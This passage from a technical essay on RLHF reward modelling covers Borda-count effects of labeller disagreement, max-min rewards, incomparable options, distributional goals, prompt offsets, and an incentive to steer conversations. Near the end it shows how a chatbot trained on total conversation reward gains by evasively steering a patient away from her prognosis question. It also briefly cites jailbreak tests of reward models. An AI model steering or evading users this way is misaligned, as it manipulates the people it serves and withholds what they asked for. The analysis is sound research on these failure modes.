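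The method breaks ties by how hard the criteria are, regardless of how much the patient cares about each. The harsh answer scores higher if accuracy is harder than kindness for the current policy, and the vague answer does if kindness is harder. This is reasonable when the criteria are all signs of one shared quality, as the method assumes. In the researchers' data, that quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Breaking ties by difficulty makes less sense when meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet, and Yazdani and colleagues leave rubrics with explicit trade-offs to future work.

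### People who disagree

People judging answers to the frightened patient's prompt can also disagree with each other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labellers' choices but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include a labeller's identity and the instructions they were following. The user's identity matters for inferring which standard a prompt calls for, but because of hidden context, we also need to ask what training does with choices from labellers who hold different standards.

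Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$, the Borda count of $a$ is its average share against the possible responses $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any reward. The reason is easiest to see without the small penalty on large rewards that the full proof includes. When the fit is as good as possible, each response's predicted wins match its actual wins:

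$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b)$$

A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The rewards therefore rank responses in the same order as the Borda counts.

This order can differ from what the majority wants. Let A be the technical biopsy answer and B the plain one, and let C be a clumsier version of B. Suppose 60% of labellers rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of labellers who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column:

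| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average, although A beats each rival by 60 to 40. If C's reward is 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so the model predicts that only 42% of labellers would choose A over B. If the developer drops C and refits the model, A comes out ahead by $\log 1.5$, about 0.41, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

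The majority preferences here contain no cycle, so a scalar reward could represent them exactly. The problem comes from fitting one reward to everyone's choices. The winner then depends on which responses the developer happened to sample, which weakens the defence that Borda count is a respectable rule and B is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last. Adding a worse copy of B was enough to make B win. The winner also depends on how often each pair is compared, and with enough extra comparisons between A and B, A would win again.

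Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that social choice theorists have long known this weakness of Borda count.

Hidden context also makes it harder to account for how much each person has at stake, which comparisons leave out. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot learns to mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, less often because most of its users come from richer families. The researchers prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

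Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards for each response. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and training fits them to the choices with the formula

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

A reward model can predict a distribution of rewards for each response, and a wide distribution is a sign that the reward depends on something hidden. One version predicts a mean and standard deviation, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on a dataset in which labellers chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The models' input did not include which instruction applied. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, differences between responses explained 89%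 of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The lower combined figure indicated that the reward depended on the hidden instruction.

They then used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, to check whether the reward models preferred a harmful response to a safe one:

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
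|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over a fixed list | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution penalises responses that score badly under one of the two instructions. This cut the rate of harmful choices to about half that of the standard model, but lowered accuracy by 2 points. The 1st percentile is also a scalar, so the experiment supports choosing a different scalar rather than abandoning scalars. The experiment tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

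A distribution of rewards for each response still doesn't show who disagrees. Suppose half the labellers are doctors who give response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 0, and half are patients who do the opposite. Both responses then have the same distribution, so a developer could see that people disagree but not that doctors prefer A.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, therefore fit a separate reward to each group. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. For each group $u$, they compare the score of the policy that would suit it best with the score of the policy trained on everyone's pooled choices, using the group's own reward for both. The gap is at least

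$$c\,\frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon}{\beta^2}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. If there are only two groups, $\epsilon$ measures how far apart their preferences are. The constant $c$ depends on the reward's features and the policy. A group that shrinks from half of the population to a tenth sees this minimum gap grow by 80%.

They then replace the average reward with the reward of the worst-off group:

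$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

When the labellers' groups are unknown, the method alternates between assigning each labeller to the reward that best explains their choices and refitting the rewards. It then trains the policy, using at each step the reward of the group that is currently doing worst.

In experiments with simulated users, a single reward model predicted minority choices correctly 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42.0% when the majority was ten times the size of the minority. Its accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. GPT-4 compared answers from trained versions of Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with answers from the original. On one pair of groups, the max-min version won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second. The version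 trained on a single reward with the ten-to-one majority won 55.1% for the first group and 45.1% for the second.

The majority lost nothing here, which suggests that many answers could please both groups. The goals were also compatible in a smaller experiment with GPT-2, where one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. When two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no single policy, including the max-min policy, can suit both as well as separate policies would. The test used only 50 prompts, and real people are unlikely to fall into such neat groups.

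The impossibility result is also a weaker objection to scalar rewards than its name suggests. If the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, the minimax theorem implies that the max-min policy is also the best policy for some fixed weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the same drift penalty. Suppose doctors give A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0, patients give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, the reference model produces A and B equally often, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The max-min policy produces A a third of the time, so both groups receive an average reward of two thirds. Training on a single scalar reward that weights the doctors' reward by 0.31 and the patients' by 0.69 produces the same policy.

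So a suitable scalar exists, but the developer can't determine its weights from the labellers' choices. The weights depend on the reference model and the strength of the drift penalty, and the max-min method in effect searches for them during training. The resulting policy also treats groups fairly only on average. It gives two patients in three the plain answer, which doesn't help a patient who gets the technical one.

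### Answers with no ranking

One person can face a conflict between standards that no voting rule would settle. Suppose the patient asks a chatbot for a letter telling her adult children about the diagnosis. It drafts one candid letter and one comforting letter, and she says that neither is better. A scalar reward must either score the letters equally or contradict her by scoring one higher.

Philosophers use small improvements to test whether two such options are really equal. Correct a misspelled name in A and call the result A+. She agrees that A+ is better than A. If A and B had the same reward, A+ would have to have a higher reward than B:

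$$r(A^+) > r(A) = r(B)$$

But she may still say that neither A+ nor B is better, because correcting a name does not settle whether to be candid or comforting. In that case A and B were never equal, and no choice of rewards fits what she says, but two separate scores do. Suppose A scores 9 for candour and 2 for comfort, A+ scores 9.1 and 2, and B scores 2 and 9. Then A+ is at least as good as A on both scores, but neither A+ nor B is at least as good as the other on both.

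The Bradley-Terry model represents her uncertainty as preferences. Suppose she always picks A+ over A, and picks at random when B is one of the two letters. The best-fitting rewards then place A+ about 0.76 above B, and B about 0.76 above A. The model therefore predicts that she would choose A+ over B 68% of the time, when she actually does so 50% of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on philosophers, including Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang, who hold that such cases are common because people value things in irreducibly different ways. People can sometimes weigh their values against each other, but they don't always have enough reasons to settle the comparison. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages: people judge the options on each value separately, combine those judgements where they can, and then decide, even if some pairs of options remain unranked.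 They suggest using vectors or ranges of utility to make hard choices visible. Abel and colleagues add that the economist Robert Aumann criticised the completeness axiom in 1962 for demanding too much of the person with the preferences.

One response to the small-improvement test is that the patient does not know which letter is better. If she thought about it longer, she might find that B was slightly better all along, by more than a corrected name is worth. The test cannot rule this out, because not knowing and having no ranking produce the same answers. But she may know everything relevant about the letters and her children and still see no fact that would settle which is better.

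A more practical defense of scalar rewards is that the chatbot has to write something. If neither letter is better, she has no complaint whichever one she gets, so breaking the tie arbitrarily does no harm. This defense is good for a single choice but weaker for training, which makes the policy repeat the arbitrary choice. If $\tau$ is small, a slight difference in reward can lead the policy to give nearly everyone the candid letter, although many of them might have chosen the comforting one if asked.

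The chatbot can also ask the user, "Should the letter be frank about the risks, or mainly reassuring?" This question is itself a response, so a scalar reward can rank it above both letters. But someone has to recognise which prompts involve a hard choice and so call for a question. A reward difference near zero is not enough to identify them, because two nearly identical letters also have a difference near zero, and asking which of those to send would be pointless.

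Language models do not yet reliably recognise when preferences do not settle a comparison. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models rankings of single items and asked them to compare bundles of items. In some pairs, neither bundle was at least as good as the other item by item, so the rankings did not determine which was better. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it had only 1 item and the other had 20, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

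On questions about partly ordered lists, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when there was none, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B often said that two items were incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them. These puzzles involve missing information rather than values that resist comparison, but a judge that fills such gaps without saying so would probably do the same with the two letters.

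### Goals about many responses

Some goals apply to a set of responses, so no single response can meet or violate them. For example, a publisher might use a chatbot to write short stories, one per request, and want half of them to end sadly.

Nor can a separate score for each story express it, if training maximises only the average score. For a given prompt, the expected reward is a weighted average over responses:

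$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;\le\; \max_y r(x,y)$$

A policy's expected reward is an average of its stories' scores, which can't exceed the highest score, so a policy that always writes the highest-scoring story does at least as well as any mixture. If the best sad story and the best happy story tie for the highest score, an even mixture of the two is among the best policies, but so is always writing the sad one. No choice of scores makes the even mixture strictly better than both always writing the sad story and always writing the happy one.

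Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call such goals distributional, as opposed to pointwise goals, which each output can meet separately. In their example, the pointwise goal is that every text be about sport, and the distributional goal is that half the texts mention a female character. They argue that rewards for individual outputs cannot enforce distributional goals, which they consider essential for reducing social bias in language models.

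Their own mathematics reveals an exception. They look for the distribution that meets the goals while staying as close as possible to the original model $a$, and show that it has the form

$$p(y) \propto a(y)\, e^{\lambda \phi(y)}$$

where $\phi(y)$ is 1 for a text with the desired feature and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a number that makes the proportion come out right. This is also the optimum for training with a drift penalty, if the reward for the feature is $\tau\lambda$. Suppose the original model ends 20% of its stories sadly. A bonus of $\tau \log 4$ for a sad ending multiplies the odds by 4, from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1, and half the stories end sadly.

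A score for each story can therefore produce the right mixture, but the score no longer measures how good a story is. For a prompt where the original model ends 40% of stories sadly, the same bonus raises the share to 73%. If the developer halves $\tau$ without changing the bonus, the first prompt's share rises from 50% to 80%. Khalifa and colleagues find the right $\lambda$ by sampling from the original model, reweighting the samples and adjusting $\lambda$ until the proportions match. A prompt-conditioned reward could use a different bonus for each prompt, but someone would have to recalculate the bonuses whenever the original model changed.

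Researchers who study agents with several objectives have a more general way to describe the difference. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of scores that an agent earns in one attempt at a task, and let $u$ be the function that turns the vector into one number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes two aims:

$$\text{scalarised expected returns: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{expected scalarised returns: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

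The function $u$, which combines the scores on different objectives into one number, can be applied either to the average scores over many attempts or to each attempt's scores before averaging. According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), the two methods are equivalent when $u$ is a weighted sum and lead to different best policies when it is not. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives, yet its combined score is zero in every attempt.

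Whether to judge each outcome separately or the average depends on who experiences the results. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that offers a better chance of cure but has side effects. Each patient cares about her own outcome, not the average over all patients, so it makes sense to judge each outcome separately. The same applies to biopsy answers, because one patient's kind answer doesn't help another who gets a cruel one. The publisher cares about the whole collection and should judge the average. The max-min objective also uses averages, so a policy that gives some patients the wrong answer can score best under it.

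*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third possibility, applying $u$ at every step and adding up the results. Suppose $u$ takes the lower of the scores for accuracy and kindness, and an answer to the frightened patient has two sentences, one accurate but cold, the other kind but empty. If the sentences score (1, 0) and (0, 1), applying $u$ to each one gives $0 + 0 = 0$. The whole answer totals 1 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, so applying $u$ to those totals gives 1. A developer who scores sentences separately therefore demands kindness in every sentence, whereas one who scores the whole answer lets a kind sentence make up for a cold one.

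For goals about many responses, the best reply on behalf of scalar rewards is to score sets of responses. If the publisher asks for ten stories in one prompt, the ten stories are a single response, and a reward can count the endings. If the requests arrive separately, the developer can sample $N$ stories during training and penalise the whole set by the squared distance between its share of sad endings and one half. When each story independently ends sadly with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

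$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Big(p - \frac12\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4N}$$

With $N = 1$, the penalty is one quarter whatever $p$ is, so it gives training no signal about the mixture. With two or more stories, the penalty is lowest when $p$ is one half. As $N$ grows, the developer moves from judging each story to judging the average.

The reward for a set is still one number, so goals of this kind do not show that training needs a vector. However, a reward of the form $r(x,y)$ cannot express them, because the value of another sad story depends on how the other stories in the set ended.

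## Comparing scores between prompts

Even when a goal concerns only one response at a time, developers often combine or compare scores from different prompts. Training averages the reward over many prompts, and a developer building a dataset may keep only the highest-scoring responses from a large collection of prompts. A prompt-conditioned reward can rank the answers to every prompt correctly and still leave it unclear whether a score of 3 for an explanation of a biopsy is as good as a 3 for a limerick.

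### Offsets cancel, scales do not

As explained earlier, comparisons can't reveal a prompt offset $c(x)$, because it raises both rewards equally and cancels from their difference. It has no effect on the best policy either. With its normalising sum written out, the optimum given earlier for a single prompt is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\tau}}$$

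Adding $c(x)$ to the rewards multiplies the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom by $e^{c(x)/\tau}$, which cancels. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it may not reach this optimum on each one. The offset still makes no difference to which policy is best, because it only adds a constant to the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+c(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[c(x)\big]$$

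The last term is the same for every policy, provided that the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive.

The prompt scale, which is the gap between the rewards of good and bad responses to one prompt, does change the optimum. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and $\tau$ is 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better answer odds of $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 3 gives it odds of $e^3$, or about 20 to 1. The larger gap also moves the policy further from the reference model, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.50 instead of 0.11.

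### What the gaps measure

If a share $p$ of labellers prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 73% gives a gap of about 1 and 95% gives about 2.9. These gaps measure how often labellers agree, not how much the choice matters to anyone, as the earlier example of the corrected typo showed.

Within one prompt this may do little harm, but it matters when a network has to improve on some prompts at the expense of others. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a shopping list, and 95% of labellers prefer a tidy list to an untidy one. The other half ask about a biopsy result, and 60% prefer an answer that mentions the risk of recurrence. The reward gaps are 2.94 and 0.41. If a change to the weights makes tidy lists 10 percentage points more common and warnings about recurrence 50 points less common, average reward rises by $0.1\times2.94=0.29$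 on the lists and falls by $0.5\times0.41=0.20$ on the biopsy questions. If we ignore the drift penalty, training favours this change, even though no labeller said that tidy lists matter more than warnings about recurrence.

Gaps from different prompts would be comparable if we also assumed that annotators' biases have the same spread for every prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, to which each annotator adds a personal bias. The model follows if the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses has a standard logistic distribution for every prompt. If the spread of that difference for some prompt is $s$ instead of 1, and the true difference in utility is $d$, the share of annotators who prefer the better response is $\sigma(d/s)$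 and the fitted gap is $d/s$.

Mentioning recurrence in the biopsy answers could be worth 2 units, with a spread of 5 across people, which gives a gap of 0.4. Tidiness in the shopping lists could be worth only 0.6 units, with a spread of 0.2, which gives a gap of 3. Recurrence matters more but gets the smaller gap because people disagree about it more, and the comparisons alone can't separate $d$ from $s$.

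*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method that learns only from which response people prefer can always select the most preferable model that training could produce. In the paper's example, a better answer to one prompt is worth 100, and better answers to two other prompts are worth 0.2 each. It is right to give up the two small gains for the large one, but the rankings don't show this because they don't record the size of each gain.

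The paper also looks for such trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on 100 held-out examples fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than before training. Trade-offs between prompts would produce this pattern, but overfitting or mislabelled examples could too, which makes the figure weaker evidence than the proof.

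Defenders of scalar rewards can accept all of this. If people also report how much better one answer is, a reward $r(x,y)$ can represent that as easily as a ranking. The defect is in the data, but inferring the context would not fix it. A system could identify the patient, apply exactly the ranking she would endorse, and still give the prompt too little weight.

### When the offset matters

Many uses of a reward model compare answers to only one prompt at a time. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a developer generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. An offset added to every answer's score doesn't change which one that is. It also cancels when a developer compares two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts.

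Bradley-Terry training does not determine the offset shared by all scores for a prompt, and this offset matters when responses to different prompts compete. Suppose two biopsy explanations score 3 and 2, and two limericks score 1.5 and 0.5. A developer who keeps the top half of these responses keeps both explanations. If both limericks' scores rise by 2, the developer keeps one explanation and one limerick, although the ranking of answers to each prompt has not changed. Similarly, if a hospital showed patients only answers that scored above 2.5, whether an answer passed would depend partly on the offset.

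Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, propose a test for this situation. It takes a collection of responses to many prompts, the reward model's scores, and quality labels from another source, such as human ratings. It keeps a fixed fraction of the responses with the highest scores and computes their average quality. If the collection has $N$ responses with quality labels $u_i$, and $S$ contains the top fraction $q$, the result is

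$$U_q=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in S}u_i,\qquad K=\mathrm{round}(qN)$$

Separately, the test reports how often the model correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt. The main experiments keep 30% of the responses.

### Training with and without prompt means

To find out whether a model can learn useful offsets, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each of 5,239 training prompts had four responses. For one prompt, let $e_i$ be the model's reward for response $i$ minus its human rating, and let bars denote averages over the four responses. The usual squared error then splits into two parts:

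$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

The first part penalises errors in the differences between responses, and the second penalises the gap between the average reward $\bar r$ and the average rating $\bar h$. One version of the model was trained on both parts. A second version was also trained on both, but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. A third was trained on only the first part, so nothing in its training fixed the offset.

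The researchers trained each version five times, at two sizes, and tested it on 1,123 new prompts:

| Size and training | Average rating of the responses kept | Accuracy within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, correct means | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion, shuffled means | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion, no means | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion, correct means | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion, shuffled means | 3.175 | 73.7% |
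| 0.6 billion, no means | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Random selection would give an average of 2.85, and selecting by the human ratings themselves would give 3.81. The larger model got 52% of the way from the first figure to the second with correct means, and 39% with no means. The correct means led to better selections in all five runs at both model sizes. But the models with no means were the most accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt, which is what most benchmarks for reward models measure. A developer who chose a model using such a benchmark would have picked a worse one for filtering data.

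A second experiment, which included the Bradley-Terry model, used pairs of responses from a later dataset, HelpSteer2, and tested the models on 378 HelpSteer prompts. Selections by the larger model with correct means had an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the Bradley-Terry model and 2.83 for random selection. When the two models instead chose the best of four responses to one prompt, the average ratings of their choices differed by only 0.016 points, too little to distinguish from chance. So a model trained in the usual way may be almost as good at comparing responses to the same prompt but noticeably worse at comparing them across prompts.

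### Subtracting the prompt mean

If offsets are arbitrary, removing them should help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with six published reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated 12 extra responses, averaged their scores, and subtracted that average from the scores of the responses under test. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged.

The selections got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the worst case, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses, which had an average rating of 3.31, with responses that averaged 2.65. The average for the whole selection therefore fell by $0.5\times(3.31-2.65)=0.33$. With two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, as judges, the average fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points. On instructions that a program can check, subtracting the mean lowered the compliance rate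 of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, the quality of the selection fell for five of the six reward models and barely changed for the sixth.

The prompt means evidently contained information about quality, since about a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's human ratings was between prompts. A prompt that is easy to answer well also tends to get good extra responses, so subtracting their average score gives a good answer to an easy prompt about the same score as a mediocre answer to a hard one.

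Three of the six reward models were trained only on comparisons within a prompt, which in theory provide no information about offsets. Their offsets were informative anyway, probably because the network applies the same weights to every prompt. If it learns from one prompt to score answers lower for factual errors, it will also give lower scores on a prompt where every answer contains errors.

But much of the variation in the offsets is unrelated to quality. On HelpSteer2, human ratings showed almost no systematic difference between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Across a larger set of models, scores tended to be lower on longer prompts, though people rated the responses to long and short prompts about equally helpful. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold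 that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2.

Whether to keep the raw offsets depends on the purpose of the selection. Average rating doesn't measure variety, and a developer might well prefer some decent answers to hard prompts over more good answers to easy ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained language models on data selected with and without the subtraction and detected no difference. Both sets of models beat the original model in only 50% to 51% of comparisons, so this check was too weak to show which selection was better for training.

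### Putting prompts on one scale

Ratings fix the offset because each label refers to a response on its own, but collecting enough of them is difficult. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from existing conversations between people and chatbots. A language model used the user's next message to classify their satisfaction with the previous answer into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. After dropping unclear cases, the researchers had about 186,000 labelled responses.

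Their reward model, also called WildReward, learns by ordinal regression, which treats the levels as ordered without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each level $k$ below the top, the model estimates the probability that the user's satisfaction $s$ exceeds $k$. The reward is

$$R=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(s>k)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Adding an offset would change the predicted probabilities and make the labels less likely, so this method keeps every prompt on the same scale.

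To test the scale, Peng and colleagues took 948 held-out responses and measured how often a response that satisfied its user scored higher than one that did not, even when the two came from unrelated conversations. WildReward ranked these pairs correctly significantly more often than reward models trained on comparisons. But the test favoured WildReward, because the conversations came from the same website as its training data and were labelled by the same method. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a test with human ratings from elsewhere. The responses that WildReward selected had an average rating of 3.24, and the averages for the six other reward models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33, so WildReward's common scale gave it no visible advantage in that test.

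Satisfaction also differs from quality, since users often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 labels affected by this, but without the corrections the reward model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. They then used the reward model to train a chatbot and improved its results on most of their benchmarks. That training compared the best and worst of eight responses to the same prompt, so the offsets cancelled and the experiment did not test the common scale. They did not try reinforcement learning, which they considered too costly and hard to stabilise.

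Another option is to keep using comparisons but include pairs of responses to different prompts. An annotator might see a biopsy explanation and a limerick, each with the request it answers, and say which answers its own request better. The Bradley-Terry likelihood then contains the difference $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$, so the data determine each prompt's offset relative to the others once the comparisons link all the prompts.

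Sun, Shen and Ton recommend such comparisons for a different reason: they may yield more accurate labels. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, as two samples from one model for the same prompt often are. Suppose an annotator picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,|\Delta r|)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in quality and a higher $\beta$ means a more careful annotator. If the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, about 67% of the labels are correct when $\beta\sigma_x$ is 1, and about 78% when it is 2. Pairing responses from different prompts increases the typical difference. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that, under fairly general conditions, this makes the labels at least as accurate on average.

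Researchers tested training on comparisons between different prompts, using existing reward models with added noise as simulated annotators. Each trained reward model then chose the best of 500 responses to a prompt. Across two datasets and six language models, the reward models chose better responses when trained on these comparisons than when trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt responses were close in quality, and it nearly vanished when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs were nearly as close in quality as deliberately similar ones, so the pairs in ordinary data may well be too close too.

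Offsets do not affect the choice among responses to one prompt, so these gains come from better labels. The simulated annotators read both scores from a single reward model, which made it trivial to compare an explanation with a limerick. People may find such comparisons much harder, or disagree about what the question means, which would make their labels noisier and could eliminate the theoretical advantage.

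### Measuring from a reference answer

Developers can also define a zero point for each prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference value $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, the reward of an answer to prompt $x$ that is good enough, and train on

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, $\log \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer $y$ to the reference answer, where $r$ is the reward for $y$ and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reward for the reference answer. Adding an offset to every reward for a prompt raises $r$ and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equally, so it cancels in the subtraction before the log-sigmoid is applied. Without $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the log-sigmoid would let an arbitrary offset change the policy.

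The transformation also compresses the reward scale within each prompt. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With the raw reward and $\tau=1$, training multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, although hardly anyone would notice the difference between them. With the transformed reward, it multiplies the odds by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01.

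The transformation would also reverse the bad trade between the shopping lists and the biopsy answers. If the less popular answer to each prompt is the reference, the gap for tidiness falls from 2.94 to $\log(0.95/0.5)=0.64$, and the gap for mentioning recurrence falls from 0.41 to $\log(0.6/0.5)=0.18$. The change to the weights that made tidy lists slightly more common and warnings about recurrence much rarer would now gain 0.06 on the shopping-list half of the prompts and lose 0.09 on the biopsy half. This is better only because the transformation limits how much a near-unanimous preference can count. It doesn't account for what recurrence means to a patient, and with slightly different numbers the same change would again be a net gain.

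The developer chooses the reference value by deciding what counts as good enough. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and estimated the score that 85% of the model's responses fall below. An answer at the reference value gets a transformed reward of $\log 0.5=-0.69$ whatever the prompt. But the same transformed reward need not mean the same quality, because an answer that beats 85% of the model's responses may be excellent for an easy question and still wrong for a hard one.

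In their experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformation improved the trade-off between quality and drift from the reference model. It helped most when they summed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats its reference on both. Suppose one answer beats its reference 90% of the time on each quality, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw rewards have the same sum for both answers, but the transformed sum is higher for the balanced answer because its probability of beating both references is $0.81/0.4455$, or about 1.8, times as high.

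### Conversations and the incentive to steer

Offsets drop out of training only if the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive. In a conversation it does, because the user's next message depends on the chatbot's last answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base their objection about steering users towards easier requests on this influence. If the system receives $R(s_t,c_t)$ in state $s_t$ and context $c_t$ (an instruction or prompt, for example), and training maximises the total over a whole history,

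$$U=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t,c_t)$$

then the system gains by getting into contexts that pay well and staying there.

A two-turn conversation shows this. Suppose a chatbot scores an average of 5 when a patient asks it to tidy up her appointment notes, and 2 when she asks about her prognosis. In the first turn she asks about her biopsy. A candid answer scores 3 and leads her to ask about her prognosis, for an average total of $3+2=5$. An evasive answer that suggests organising her notes scores only 1, but she takes the suggestion, and the average total is $1+5=6$, so training on the total favours evasion. Steering her towards the notes gives a higher average total whenever it lowers the first-turn score by less than 3.

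The reward model may have ranked the answers to each of these messages correctly. The incentive comes entirely from the averages of 5 and 2, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine. A different offset could instead reward the chatbot for steering patients towards frightening questions about their prognosis. Scoring all prompts on a common scale does not remove the incentive. If people are easier to satisfy when they ask for tidy notes, a reward model trained on satisfaction would correctly give those requests a higher average, and the chatbot would still gain by encouraging them.

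Policy-gradient training normally subtracts a baseline from the reward, and this might seem to solve the problem. In its usual form, the baseline only reduces the noise in the updates. Let $G_t$ be the total reward from turn $t$ onwards. The update follows the average of

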